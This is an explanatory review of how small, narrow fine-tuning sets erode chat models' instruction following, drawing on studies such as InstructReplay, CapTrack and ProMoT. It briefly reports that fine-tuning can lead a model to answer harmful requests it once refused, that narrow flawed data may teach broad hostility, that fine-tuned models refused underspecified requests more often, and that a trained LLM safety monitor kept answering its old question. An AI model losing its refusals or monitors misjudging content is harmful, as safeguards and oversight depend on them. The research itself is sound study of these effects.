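# How small, narrow fine-tuning sets overwrite a language model's general instruction following

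## Fine-tuning, adapters and how instruction following is tested

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on new examples of the behaviour its user wants. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on a few thousand questions and answers about its own procedures. The method is cheap and usually teaches the new task, but it also tends to change how the model answers everything else. After fine-tuning on a few thousand short factual answers, a chat model may reply to a request for a letter with a single sentence, ignore an instruction about layout, or answer a harmful request that it used to refuse. This can happen even when the new training data contains no letters, layout instructions or harmful requests. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for safety because developers use the same kind of training to add refusals and other safeguards.

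### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model that only continues the text it is given. For example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book). An instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, replies that the capital is Paris.

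*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that follows a public recipe, runs post-training in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict given answers to given prompts. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer against fixed rules and the training favors answers that pass.

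Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use large datasets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and then about 2.15 million prompts for the SFT stage of the chat version. Of those prompts, 136,833 teach precise instruction following. The paper also reports how the choice of data affects scores on IFEval, a benchmark of prompts whose format constraints a program can check. On an earlier model, a base mix of 100,000 examples gave a score of 61.7. Adding instruction-following examples raised it to 74.1, and adding mathematics examples lowered it to 54.0. Format compliance, meaning doing what a prompt says about the form of the answer, therefore depends on the rest of the training set even when a model is first being trained as an assistant.

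A language model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template converts a list of messages into that sequence and inserts fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation describes two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. In many templates, a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes just before the answer, and if a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead. Assistant behavior therefore depends partly on a few tokens that precede every answer, whatever the topic. Fine-tuning data normally pass through the same template, so the new answers follow the same markers as the old ones did.

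### What the training minimizes

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small chat models on new facts. Their SFT loss is the standard one, the token-level cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer. The answer has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that position. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to a token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. For each token in the given answer, the loss penalizes the model for assigning it a low probability. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165 (*The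 Craft of Post-Training*, No Starch Press, 2026).

Some details of the formula matter later. The sum runs over answer tokens only, so the model gets no training in predicting prompts. At each position the model sees the given answer so far, and never its own attempt. The scored tokens normally include the one that ends the answer, so a set of short answers directly trains the model to stop early. And because the loss averages within each answer, a ten-token reply counts for as much as a reply of three hundred tokens. (Other versions simply add up all the tokens, which gives long answers more weight.)

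### Why prompts outside the training set change too

The loss formula has no term for prompts outside $D$. Suppose two settings of the weights give identical probabilities to all the training answers, but when asked for a letter, one produces a good letter and the other produces nonsense. Both settings have the same loss, so minimizing it does not constrain how the model writes letters.

That would do no harm if each prompt had its own weights, but every prompt runs through the same ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, reproduces an equation by Ren and Sutherland for what one training step on a pair $(x, y)$ does to the prediction at some other prompt $x'$. Leaving out a small remainder, it reads:

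$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

From right to left, $G$ is the training example's correction to the model's raw output scores at $x$. $K$, the product of the two prompts' gradients, measures how much a weight change that moves the scores at $x$ also moves the scores at $x'$. $A$ converts the change in scores into a change in log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. When $K$ is zero, the step doesn't affect the model's predictions at $x'$, but when $K$ is large, it changes them too, even if that is unintended.

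*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found, in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, that $K$ stays fairly stable through training, so examples that influence each other early continue to do so. In language models, the equation applies directly only to the first token of an answer. When a template ends every prompt with the same marker, a medical question and a request for a poem look alike just before that token, so one would expect considerable overlap there. The equation doesn't determine the amount of overlap, which has to be measured experimentally.

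Shi and colleagues used 9,600 question–answer pairs and 32 pairs per update, which makes 9,600 / 32 = 300 updates. Their answers average about 30 tokens, so the model trains on roughly 290,000 answer tokens in all. The pretraining of Olmo 3 used about twenty million times as many. But the learning rate for full fine-tuning in this experiment was 0.00001, which according to the RLHF Book was also the peak rate in OLMo 2's original instruction tuning. All 300 updates also favor short factual answers, whereas updates from a broad training set favor many different kinds of answers.

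### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. $B$ starts at zero, so before the first update the adapted model is identical to the original. In practice a constant factor, $\alpha / r$, scales the product $BA$.

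Matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 are common in models with seven billion weights. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 numbers in such a matrix. At rank 16, LoRA trains 4,096 × 16 numbers for $B$ and 16 × 4,096 for $A$, a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only the matrices of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Shi and colleagues also adapted the feed-forward layers in their LoRA comparison runs.

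The model multiplies every input by $W + BA$, so an adapter trained on biomedical questions is equally active when the user asks for a poem. LoRA does limit the range of changes that training can make to each matrix, and Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that models lose less of their earlier performance with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. A developer can also recover the original model exactly by subtracting $BA$.

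### Comparing the new model with the old one

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the fine-tuned one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two models agree completely. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the new one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51; swap the two models and it is 0.37, so the order matters.

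On-policy data are training answers that the model being trained generates. Ordinary SFT data are off-policy because people or other models wrote the answers, which the model being trained might have been very unlikely to produce.

Replay means mixing earlier data, or the original model's own answers, into the new training data so that the loss again includes some terms for old behavior. Developers can train on the replayed answers as on any others, or add a penalty on the KL divergence at each of their tokens. This penalty acts directly only on the contexts it covers. It affects other contexts "only through shared parameters", as Shi and colleagues put it, so the choice of what to replay is important.

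### How a program checks an answer

It is hard to score whether a model has followed an instruction such as "be funny". Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with IFEval, a benchmark that tests only constraints a simple program can verify. There are 25 types of constraint, including a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an exact number of bullet points, JSON output and no commas. The team added one to three constraints to each basic request, removed illogical combinations, rephrased the rest and edited them by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts.

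One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The program checks for capital letters. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, one of the original models wrote a lowercase letter of 155 words and passed. After fine-tuning on biomedical facts, the same model replied "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." and failed because of the capital P. With a lowercase p it would have passed, despite being a single sentence rather than a letter. IFEval measures format compliance, not the quality of the answer. It can even overrate a terse model, because a one-line answer automatically meets the 487-word limit set by another prompt.

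Strict scoring checks the answer unchanged. Loose scoring also checks versions with the asterisks for bold or italic type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and accepts the answer if any version passes. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets all its constraints, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level under strict scoring. Current models do better. Ettinger and colleagues report 93.8 for their best model, but only 68.1 on IFBench, another test of the same ability. Shi and colleagues used strict prompt-level accuracy on 120 of the prompts, so each prompt is worth 0.83 percentage points in their results.

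Many other benchmarks don't require the model to write anything. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, is often scored this way. In the setup of Shi and colleagues, the program gives the model five solved questions, a new question and the start of an answer, then measures the probability the model assigns to each option. The most probable option counts as the model's choice. Suppose fine-tuning has left 40% of the probability on the correct letter and 10% on the three wrong letters combined, and has moved the other 50% to words that would start a sentence. This method still marks the question as correct.

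A benchmark that scores generated answers is stricter. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Shi and colleagues let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, and a program then searched the text for a final answer. If the program found none in the expected form, the score was zero, regardless of what knowledge the model had retained. A model with its knowledge intact can therefore do badly on this kind of test and well on the other, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues found. The distinction also matters for interpreting the evidence on LoRA, because Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting on multiple-choice tests that they scored from the model's predicted probabilities.

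Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, turn this into a classification that separates what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about form and procedure. They define forgetting as any systematic drift that makes one of the three worse. This definition is broader than the usual one, loss of knowledge, and fits the case of the letter better. Their results also give a reason not to rely on IFEval alone, since a large model they trained on legal data held steady on IFEval and on a test of knowledge but lost 16.4% on robustness across languages.

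There are four competing explanations for these changes. One is that the training answers shift the model's answer-type prior, meaning the lengths, forms and labels it favors regardless of the prompt. Another is that the new training hides the old behavior but leaves it in the weights, so the model could recover it with little or no retraining. Some researchers argue that the model learns a broader trait than the task itself, such as general hostility from examples that are flawed in one narrow way. The most modest explanation is that the training recipe causes the damage, in which case gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate or fewer updates, would teach the same task with much less damage.

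## What changes after a few thousand narrow examples

In the experiment where fine-tuning reduced a 155-word lowercase letter to one sentence, Shi and colleagues measured the damage on five general benchmarks. They used three chat models with three to four billion weights each (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct) and two sets of 9,600 question–answer pairs. One set covers facts from technical documents on energy and engineering. The other covers biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. One training question is how a nanoparticle form of the drug simvastatin changed the volume of brain damage from a stroke, compared with the plain drug. They trained each model on each set separately, starting from its original weights each time, to produce six fine-tuned models.

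The training taught the facts. The share of confirmed correct answers rose by between 7.6 and 26.0 points, with an average of 15.2, on test questions that reworded the same facts. But every general benchmark score that depended on a written answer fell.

| Benchmark | Task | Average change (points) | Range over the six models | Median answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey format constraints | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 → 20 words |
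| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve reasoning puzzles | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 → 54 words |
| HumanEval+ | Write working program functions | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 → 23 words |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 → 42 words |
| MMLU | None; the program compares the probabilities of the options | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | No written answer |

The same 9,600 examples can ruin an ability in one model and barely affect it in another. After training on the biomedical set, SmolLM3 solved none of the 64 programming problems, down from 33. Phi-4-mini went from 199 correct answers to 10 on the 270 reasoning puzzles. Qwen3, after the same biomedical questions, lost only six points in mathematics. A developer who tests a single model on a single benchmark could therefore easily misjudge the effect of the training.

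The tests were small, with 64 programming problems, 100 mathematics problems and 120 IFEval prompts. All six models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. A difference of two or three points in any one model means little, but sampling error can't account for falls of 30 or 40 points.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

On BIG-Bench Hard it is possible to see roughly what kind of failure the models produced, because Shi and colleagues counted separately the answers from which their program could extract no result. That share rose from 6% to 45%. Over all six models there were 1,620 answers before and after training:

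| | Correct | Wrong | No result found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,154 | 370 | 96 |
| Fine-tuned models | 571 | 328 | 721 |

The number of readable wrong answers went down. Among the answers that the program could read, 76% were correct before and 64% after, a real decline but a much smaller one than the headline figure. A large part of the measured loss involves answers in the wrong form, but the count doesn't show how many of the 721 unreadable answers contain the right solution. An unreadable answer may well be wrong too, because a model that jumps to a conclusion in a few words skips the working that these puzzles usually need.

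MMLU has the opposite weakness, since its scoring can't detect changes in written answers. The average score can also stay flat when the model gets some questions newly right and others newly wrong.

### Is it only that the answers are short?

The training answers average about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions average about 340. The fine-tuned models may simply have learned to be brief, and that brevity may be what lowers their scores everywhere.

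Shi and colleagues compared 60 models they had fine-tuned with ten different methods, and found that models that kept more of their original answer length also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was highest on the reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard (0.84), followed by MATH-500 (0.81) and IFEval (0.77). However, a method that changes the model less will tend to preserve both length and accuracy, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

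The IFEval results by type of constraint are more informative. If brevity were the whole trouble, constraints on length ought to suffer most.

| Type of constraint | Instructions per model | Original models (% met) | Fine-tuned models (% met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required opening or ending | 13 | 89.7 | 12.8 |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 12 | 100.0 | 23.6 |
| Answer in a given language | 5 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
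| Combinations, such as two separate answers | 16 | 72.9 | 10.4 |
| Layout, such as sections, lists or JSON | 36 | 89.8 | 35.2 |
| Keywords | 44 | 81.8 | 50.8 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84.1 | 63.8 |
| Length | 32 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 90.5 | 81.0 |

Length constraints lost only 11 points, while constraints on structure and content lost 55 or more. Part of the reason is that a terse answer meets any upper limit on words and seldom contains a forbidden comma. But this doesn't explain some of the worst losses. A one-sentence answer can still begin with a required phrase, or be in Kannada if the user asks for it. The figure for languages is the least reliable in the table because it rests on just five instructions per model. The lowercase letter comes from one of the more robust categories.

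A second check takes only the questions that the original model answered correctly and groups the fine-tuned model's answers by their length relative to the original's. On MATH-500, 93% of the answers below a quarter of the original length were wrong, as were 41% of those that kept roughly the original length. The corresponding figures are 79% and 43% on IFEval, and 95% and 27% on BIG-Bench Hard. The length-matched groups are tiny for MATH-500 (17 answers) and IFEval (28), but the one for BIG-Bench Hard has 464. Some failures would occur even after harmless training, because any change to a model alters a few borderline answers. Training the same models with replay gives an idea of that background level. Their failure rate at matched length was then 7% to 11%, well below the 27% to 43% after ordinary fine-tuning.

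In an older experiment with a similar result, *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on three tasks that require the answer to stay close to a supplied text. The tasks were extracting short answers from passages, answering search queries in a sentence, and summarizing news, with average answer lengths of 6, 23 and 76 tokens. After this training, GPT-4's ratings of how well the model followed open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%.

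The team worried that GPT-4 was marking the answers down merely for being short, so they compared a random sample of prompts with prompts on which the new answer was about as long as the old one. The score fell by 36.8% on the random sample and by 22.0% on the second group, so a considerable loss remains even where length hardly changed. The difference between the two drops doesn't reliably measure the effect of length, because the groups contain different prompts, and those in the second group probably called for short answers in the first place. The training sets were also far larger than a few thousand examples (over half a million in total), so we can infer little about small sets from the size of the drop.

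Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They first trained a base model, LLaMA-7B, on the text-bound tasks and then on general instruction data with answers of about 305 tokens. The model's answers became longer and less faithful. Faithfulness, which measures how far the supplied text supports the answer, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and sentence-length answers. It fell in short answers as well as long ones. The usual score for such tasks, which counts word sequences shared by the answer and a reference, fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. So new training can displace an earlier habit whether the new answers are shorter or longer, and a standard benchmark for the earlier task may not show the loss.

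### Habits about labels

Many narrow training sets have answers of one or two tokens, such as "positive" or "negative". A model trained on these sets learns which labels to use and how often, but it can't learn much about essays.

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, used ten datasets covering mathematics, code, sentence comparison, sentiment and toxicity. They trained nine separate LoRA adapters on 10,000 examples each and tested every adapter across the whole range of tasks, using a larger language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a base model with no assistant training to lose. The results therefore concern how answer habits transfer between tasks and can't directly show that fine-tuning overwrites a chat model's instruction following.

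In one test, the model labels customer reviews from the shopping site Flipkart as positive, neutral or negative. Its scores vary widely after training on a different task.

| Training set | Its task | Accuracy on Flipkart reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.55 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 85.55 |
| Pile | Toxic or harmless text | 83.90 |
| Magicoder | Programming | 70.90 |
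| MetaMath | Mathematics problems | 46.10 |
| Amazon | Product reviews, one to five stars | 39.95 |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 12.10 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 5.85 |

Similarity of subject is a poor predictor of how training on one dataset affects the score on another. Amazon reviews are the closest match to Flipkart reviews, but training on them lowered the Flipkart score by 24 points, while training on toxic text raised it by 20. Accuracy after training on MNLI was 5.85%, far below what random guessing among the three labels would give.

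The model fine-tuned on MNLI may have carried its MNLI labels over to the Flipkart reviews. MNLI uses three labels, and the only one it shares with Flipkart is "neutral". About 81% of the reviews are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral, so a model using MNLI labels would score close to the observed result, even if it answered "neutral" every time. The accuracy figure alone can't confirm this, since other kinds of unusable answer would also score near zero. The good results also call for caution, because the 85.55% after IMDB is only about four points better than calling every review positive.

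Krishna and colleagues made a second version of the Flipkart training set, in which half the reviews were negative, to separate the effect of label frequencies from the effect of the task. They tested models trained on each version on IMDB, which is evenly split between positive and negative reviews. The model trained on the original, unbalanced set scored 77.15%, while the one trained on the balanced set scored 57.80%, not far above chance, because it labeled too many film reviews negative.

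This is the opposite of what we would expect if models just copied the proportions of their training labels, since the test set was also balanced. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model relied on review length instead. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so the balanced set gives the model many more examples that link length to negative sentiment. Positive and negative film reviews on IMDB have similar lengths, so relying on length would cause errors there. The same comparison is less clear on the toxicity test. The paper reports 50.05% for the balanced version and 39.10% for the original, but elsewhere it gives 49.10% for what appears to be the same original model, which would leave almost no difference.

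A further test asked whether the labels had to be right. The team trained one adapter on correctly labeled Amazon reviews and another on deliberately mislabeled ones. On IMDB the two scored 48.65% and 48.80%, and on Flipkart 15.85% and 16.75%. Whatever the training carried over to these tasks, it evidently didn't depend on matching each review to its proper rating. (These scores are well below those in the main comparison, so the setup must have differed in some way, and only the contrast between the two adapters is usable.)

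On mathematics and programming tasks, adapters trained on classification mostly gave answers about as long as the base model's, although the toxicity adapter's were noticeably longer. Several of them also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the Flipkart adapter raised accuracy from 9.78% to 14.59%. In contrast, the answer lengths of adapters trained on longer answers tended to fall between those of the base model and the new training data on other generation tasks. The programming adapter raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 3.6 for an adapter trained on short arithmetic, perhaps because programming answers are closer in length to worked solutions.

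### Letters and punchlines

Two small experiments on a chat model show how closely the damage can follow the form of the training answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. The first dataset was OpinionQA, which has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On a question about education spending, 53.8% of respondents chose A, 34.0% B, 8.2% C and 3.9% D, and the training pushed the model's probabilities for the four letters toward those shares. Jo used 70% of the questions, or about 1,050, to train Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

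After fine-tuning, the model did worse on MMLU. Its recall, here the share of questions answered correctly, fell on almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted, and its probabilities were spread more evenly over the answer letters. Jo also gave the model eight open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a short story, and collected 100 answers to each. These answers showed no discernible change from the original model's.

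The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most common answers to questions such as what people read besides books. Jo used about 870 questions, and the training answers were words instead of letters. In contrast to the first dataset, this one raised MMLU recall but made the open answers shorter. About one story in three broke off early, and the jokes consistently stopped after the setup, such as "Why couldn't the bicycle stand up by itself?" Each training answer ended with a marker, and Jo thinks the model learned to produce it too soon.

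Training on about a thousand letter answers harmed performance on a test that uses letters but not the model's prose, and training on a similar number of short phrases did the reverse. Shi and colleagues found that scores based on option probabilities held steady after training on factual sentences, but the fall on MMLU shows that other fine-tuning can lower such scores.

Jo describes the first result as a loss of general knowledge, but also suggests a simpler cause, that training on the answer letters of opinion questions disrupted the model's use of letters elsewhere. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Because survey answers are divided, the training directly rewards spreading probability over several letters, which would explain the less confident predictions. But flattening the probabilities evenly wouldn't change which letter comes first, so the drop in recall needs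 some further cause. The eight open questions also don't test much knowledge, and Jo judged the answers by reading them instead of scoring them. The study has one author and uses a very small model, and it is useful mainly for the contrast between the two datasets.

### Cases with little forgetting

Further training does not always do as much damage as it did to the six factual models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of published models, before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Its measure of forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that went from right to wrong. If ten questions in every hundred went from right to wrong and another ten went from wrong to right, $F$ is 10%, even though the model's average score is unchanged.

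Some of those changes are lucky guesses that later failed. For questions with $k$ options, they estimate this part as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-a_{\text{post}}\bigr)$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. The first factor estimates how many questions the model originally got right by luck. With four options, a model that guesses misses three times for every hit, so 20% wrong answers imply about 6.7% lucky ones. Multiplying by the 20% of wrong answers afterwards gives 1.3%, and subtracting that from the raw 10% leaves forgetting of 8.7%.

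On this measure, Harmon and colleagues call anything below 10% low and anything from 10% to 20% moderate. Most pairs fell in those two bands, and larger models generally forgot less. Forgetting was particularly low after training on small datasets. The s1.1 and LIMO models, which are chat models further trained on small collections of worked reasoning problems, showed minimal forgetting in every category.

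That result seems to conflict with the 45-point loss on IFEval, since both involve small training sets on a limited subject. But the two studies measure different things. According to Thede and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the study without the IFEval result covers knowledge, reasoning, robustness and willingness to answer, but not instruction following. The training answers also differ in form. Reasoning sets contain long worked solutions, which suited the test because Harmon and colleagues prompted the chat models to reason step by step before answering. Sentence-long factual answers suit hardly any of the tests that Shi and colleagues used.

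The item-by-item method also has weaknesses. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a question can change from right to wrong with no training at all, and Harmon and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated runs. More important here, a right answer counts as forgotten if the scorer can't read its format. The clearest example is OpenCodeReasoner, a family of models trained on a large but narrow set of programming problems, which showed high forgetting throughout. When the researchers read individual answers, they found that if the options were numbers, these models gave the number instead of the letter. Other models trained on code put their answers inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues added a language model as a judge to catch these cases, and they warn that the amount of forgetting can depend heavily on how one extracts the answer.

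Thede and colleagues provide a different kind of exception, in which instruction following holds up while other behavior changes. Besides the large Qwen model that kept its IFEval score and lost 16.4% on multilingual tests, they trained six others from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families on legal and medical material. The training mixture had 60,000 examples, half of them general, so this was neither a small set nor a strictly narrow one. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, the families compare as follows, with each figure a percentage of the original model's value:

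| Family | Instruction following | Verbosity | Use of lists, tables and similar formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −2.1% | −3.4% | −6.9% |
| Gemma | −2.9% | −39.3% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA | −13.5% | −35.8% | −41.3% |

The Gemma models' answers shrank by more than a third, about as much as LLaMA's, yet the models followed explicit instructions almost as well as before. A model can evidently become much terser by default and still produce a particular format when a user asks for it. IFEval alone would have shown little change in these models, although anyone who used them daily would have noticed the difference. They also became much more likely to refuse requests that lacked necessary information, attempting an answer 54.9% less often.

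Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models across sizes from 4 to 80 billion weights. The two studies used different training data and measures, so their findings may not actually contradict each other. Still, we can't assume that the losses in the 4-billion-weight factual models would carry over to a model twenty times as large, or that they would vanish.

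To test whether the specialized subject caused the decline, the same team replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general instruction data from Tulu 3, a public collection, and repeated the training on the medium-sized models. Some abilities declined less than with the legal mixture, and others declined more. Instruction following got slightly worse, even though it is much of what the general data teach.

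## The view that the training answers set a new default form

The examples in a narrow fine-tuning set differ in content but share a form. The answers may all be single labels, all short sentences or all worked solutions. On this view, the shared form is the strongest signal in the data because every update pushes the model toward it, and the model learns it first. The model then defaults to that form on all prompts, including those that call for something else. Shi and colleagues offer a version of this view as their hypothesis for why their models became terse.

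If this view is right, fine-tuned models should fail by imitating their training answers. Changing the form of the training data but not its content should also change which instructions the models fail to follow.

### True or false

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of the idea in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the answer is always "True" or "False". Since mT5 had no assistant training, they tested its other abilities with prompts that contained one or more solved examples.

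After 300 updates, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 updates, so were more than 99% of its answers to prompts asking for a translation from English to German. The model gave these answers even though each prompt included a solved example with the right kind of answer.

Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. They define format broadly to include whatever the answers have in common, such as language, typical length, punctuation and letter case.

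To find out when the model learns the form, they shuffled the labels of the training examples so that "True" and "False" were unrelated to the sentences. A model can learn the form of the answers from such data but not the task. They computed the gradient, which gives the direction of the next weight change, on the same batch of sentences with the real labels and with the shuffled ones. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. At the start of training, the similarity was close to 1, so the correctness of the labels made almost no difference to the first update. After 400 updates, it was about 0.2. By then nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False", and the remaining updates mostly taught the model which label goes with which sentences.

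### Moving the form into a removable prompt

Wang and colleagues used this timing to design a two-stage training method, ProMoT. The first stage freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Since training teaches the form first, the soft prompt should absorb it. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached, so the model's weights need little change to produce the form. After training, the user keeps the soft prompt for the trained task and removes it for everything else.

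The team tried the method on RTE and, separately, on English-to-French translation. The table shows scores on other tasks, with four solved examples in each prompt. Each row has its own scale.

| Test | Original mT5 | RTE, standard | RTE, ProMoT | French, standard | French, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
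| English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| News summaries | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Another entailment test | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |

ProMoT did not reduce accuracy on RTE, which was 92.8% compared with 92.1% for standard fine-tuning. Standard training on French translation reduced scores for translation into German and Romanian to almost nothing, while ProMoT raised both well above the original model's. The model had evidently learned something about translation in general, which the habit of answering in French would have hidden under standard training. Even with ProMoT, however, summaries got worse after the French training, and the German translation score fell by more than half after training on RTE.

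The order of the stages matters. When the team trained the soft prompt and the model together, the model scored 0.75 on trivia questions with one solved example, compared with 17.64 for ProMoT. With a fixed random prompt, it scored about the same, at 0.83.

It is less clear that ProMoT works by separating form from content. The soft prompt alone, with the model frozen, already reached 91.3% on RTE, so it had learned nearly the whole task. The second stage may have done little damage because the model had little left to learn. This objection is weaker for translation, where the model clearly learned a good deal in the second stage. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee how much of the form the soft prompt learns.

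### Forms other than labels

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, compared training on labels with training on longer text. They took copies of a small base model, OLMo-1B, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on 6,000 examples of one task. Models trained to classify did 61.4% worse on average at writing tasks such as summaries, while those trained to write showed no significant change at classification.

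The first result fits the view well, and the second is not evidence against it. The classification score was computed by comparing only the probabilities of the labels, as the MMLU score often is, so a new tendency to answer in sentences could not lower it. The original models also scored at chance on these tasks, so there was no skill for fine-tuning to erase.

A cleaner test changes only the form of the training answers. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a marked block before they answer, but many fine-tuning sets contain only answers. A developer can either put an empty block in each training answer or leave the block out. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) compares the two when training on chemistry questions. Llama-R1-8B produced valid reasoning traces on only 58% of school mathematics problems after training without the block, and on 100% after training with the empty block.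 The chemistry was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the training data represented the missing reasoning. Using a model's own standard convention for missing reasoning was not reliably safer.

Training on labels can also make a model keep answering the training question when the prompt asks a different one. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) trained a model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text was harmful, then gave it similar texts and asked whether the user was French. The model still said "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before the training. The paper calls this sticking. In a related failure, overflowing, the model applies a broader category than the prompt describes. Later training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy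 on the original task. Sticking fits the idea of a default form only loosely, because the model kept the rule for choosing labels as well as the labels themselves.

### How one update changes another answer

None of these experiments explains why training on a mathematics answer would affect how a model answers a question about law. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive an explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* by taking the equation for how one prompt influences another and applying it to single tokens.

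Take an existing behavior $o$, which consists of a context $s_o$ and the token $y_o$ that the model ought to produce there. Then take a training token $u$, with its own context $s_u$ and target $y_u$. The quantity of interest is how much one update on $u$ changes the log-probability of the existing behavior:

$$\Delta(o,u) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_o \mid s_o) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_o \mid s_o)$$

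Here $\pi$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities. The update moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient of $\log \pi(y_u \mid s_u)$. For a small step, $\Delta(o,u)$ is therefore about $\eta$ times the dot product of the gradients for the training token and the existing behavior.

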